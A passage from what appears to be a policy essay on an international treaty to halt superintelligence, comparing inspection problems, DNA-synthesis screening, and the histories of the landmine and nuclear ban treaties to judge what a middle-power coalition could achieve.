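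He is too pessimistic about the largest projects, which inspectors could trace because they need huge numbers of chips and enough electricity for a city. His objection is stronger for smaller projects and for research on better algorithms, which could go on in an ordinary office. It is stronger still for a coalition without the superpowers, because the sites that most need inspecting would be in the United States and China, and neither would have agreed to let inspectors in. Members could still learn something from chip sales and satellite pictures, but not enough to tell a permitted training run from a forbidden one.

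Hague's alternative also depends on the United States and China. His main example is DNA synthesis, where a deal among nine countries on screening orders would cover about 65% of the world's 1,023 suppliers. The nine include the United States and China, which have 390 of those suppliers between them. Without them, the deal would cover only 270, or 26%.

### Landmines and nuclear weapons

Middle powers have written treaties over the objections of great powers before, and two of them suggest very different futures for an AI treaty.

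In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa 14 months later to sign a ban on anti-personnel landmines, although no text existed yet. Austria wrote the early drafts, and the final talks took place in Oslo in September 1997. The United States asked for an exception for Korea and a long delay before the ban applied to it. The other governments refused, and the United States did not join. Neither did China or Russia. In December, 122 countries signed the treaty.

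The Mine Ban Treaty changed behaviour even outside its membership, but the effect has not lasted. In 2014 the United States promised not to use anti-personnel mines except on the Korean peninsula. President Trump withdrew the promise in 2020. President Biden restored it, but in November 2024 he agreed to send mines to Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania then left the treaty in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February, which left 161 parties. All five fear Russia, which never joined.

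No state has withdrawn from the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, but its membership includes no nuclear-armed states or NATO members. It had 74 parties in late 2025. The Netherlands was the only NATO member to take part in the talks, and it cast the only vote against the text. Singapore abstained.

| | Landmine ban | Nuclear ban |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | 161 (February 2026) | 74 (late 2025) |
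| Great powers inside | Britain and France | None |
| American allies inside | Most | Hardly any |
| Recent withdrawals | Five | None |

A treaty to halt superintelligence would resemble the nuclear ban much more than the landmine ban. Landmines were useful but cheap and replaceable, so most armies could give them up. The American and Chinese governments both treat AI as central to their power, as nuclear states treat their weapons, and allies who rely on that power for protection would be reluctant to condemn it. Some middle powers could withhold essential parts of AI chips, which gives them leverage that no party to the nuclear ban had over American warheads. But most of the countries with this leverage, including the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, refused to join the nuclear ban.

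Coalition members might also abandon an agreement, as Finland, Estonia and Latvia did with the landmine treaty. All three signed the September call on AI. They had kept the landmine treaty for years but left because a hostile neighbour was not bound by it, and a limit on military AI would put them in the same position from its first day.

A more modest text could follow the landmine treaty's path. Members might require developers to have models tested before selling them in member countries, and to report serious incidents to every member. No country would have to give up a weapon or stop selling to its best customer, and American companies would have a commercial reason to comply, as most did when they signed the EU's code of practice. The treaty wouldn't cover models that companies kept for their own use, so it would do little about superintelligence. It would suit Canada, which could set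 a date and invite governments to sign, as it did for the landmine treaty, while Britain's testers wrote most of the technical clauses.
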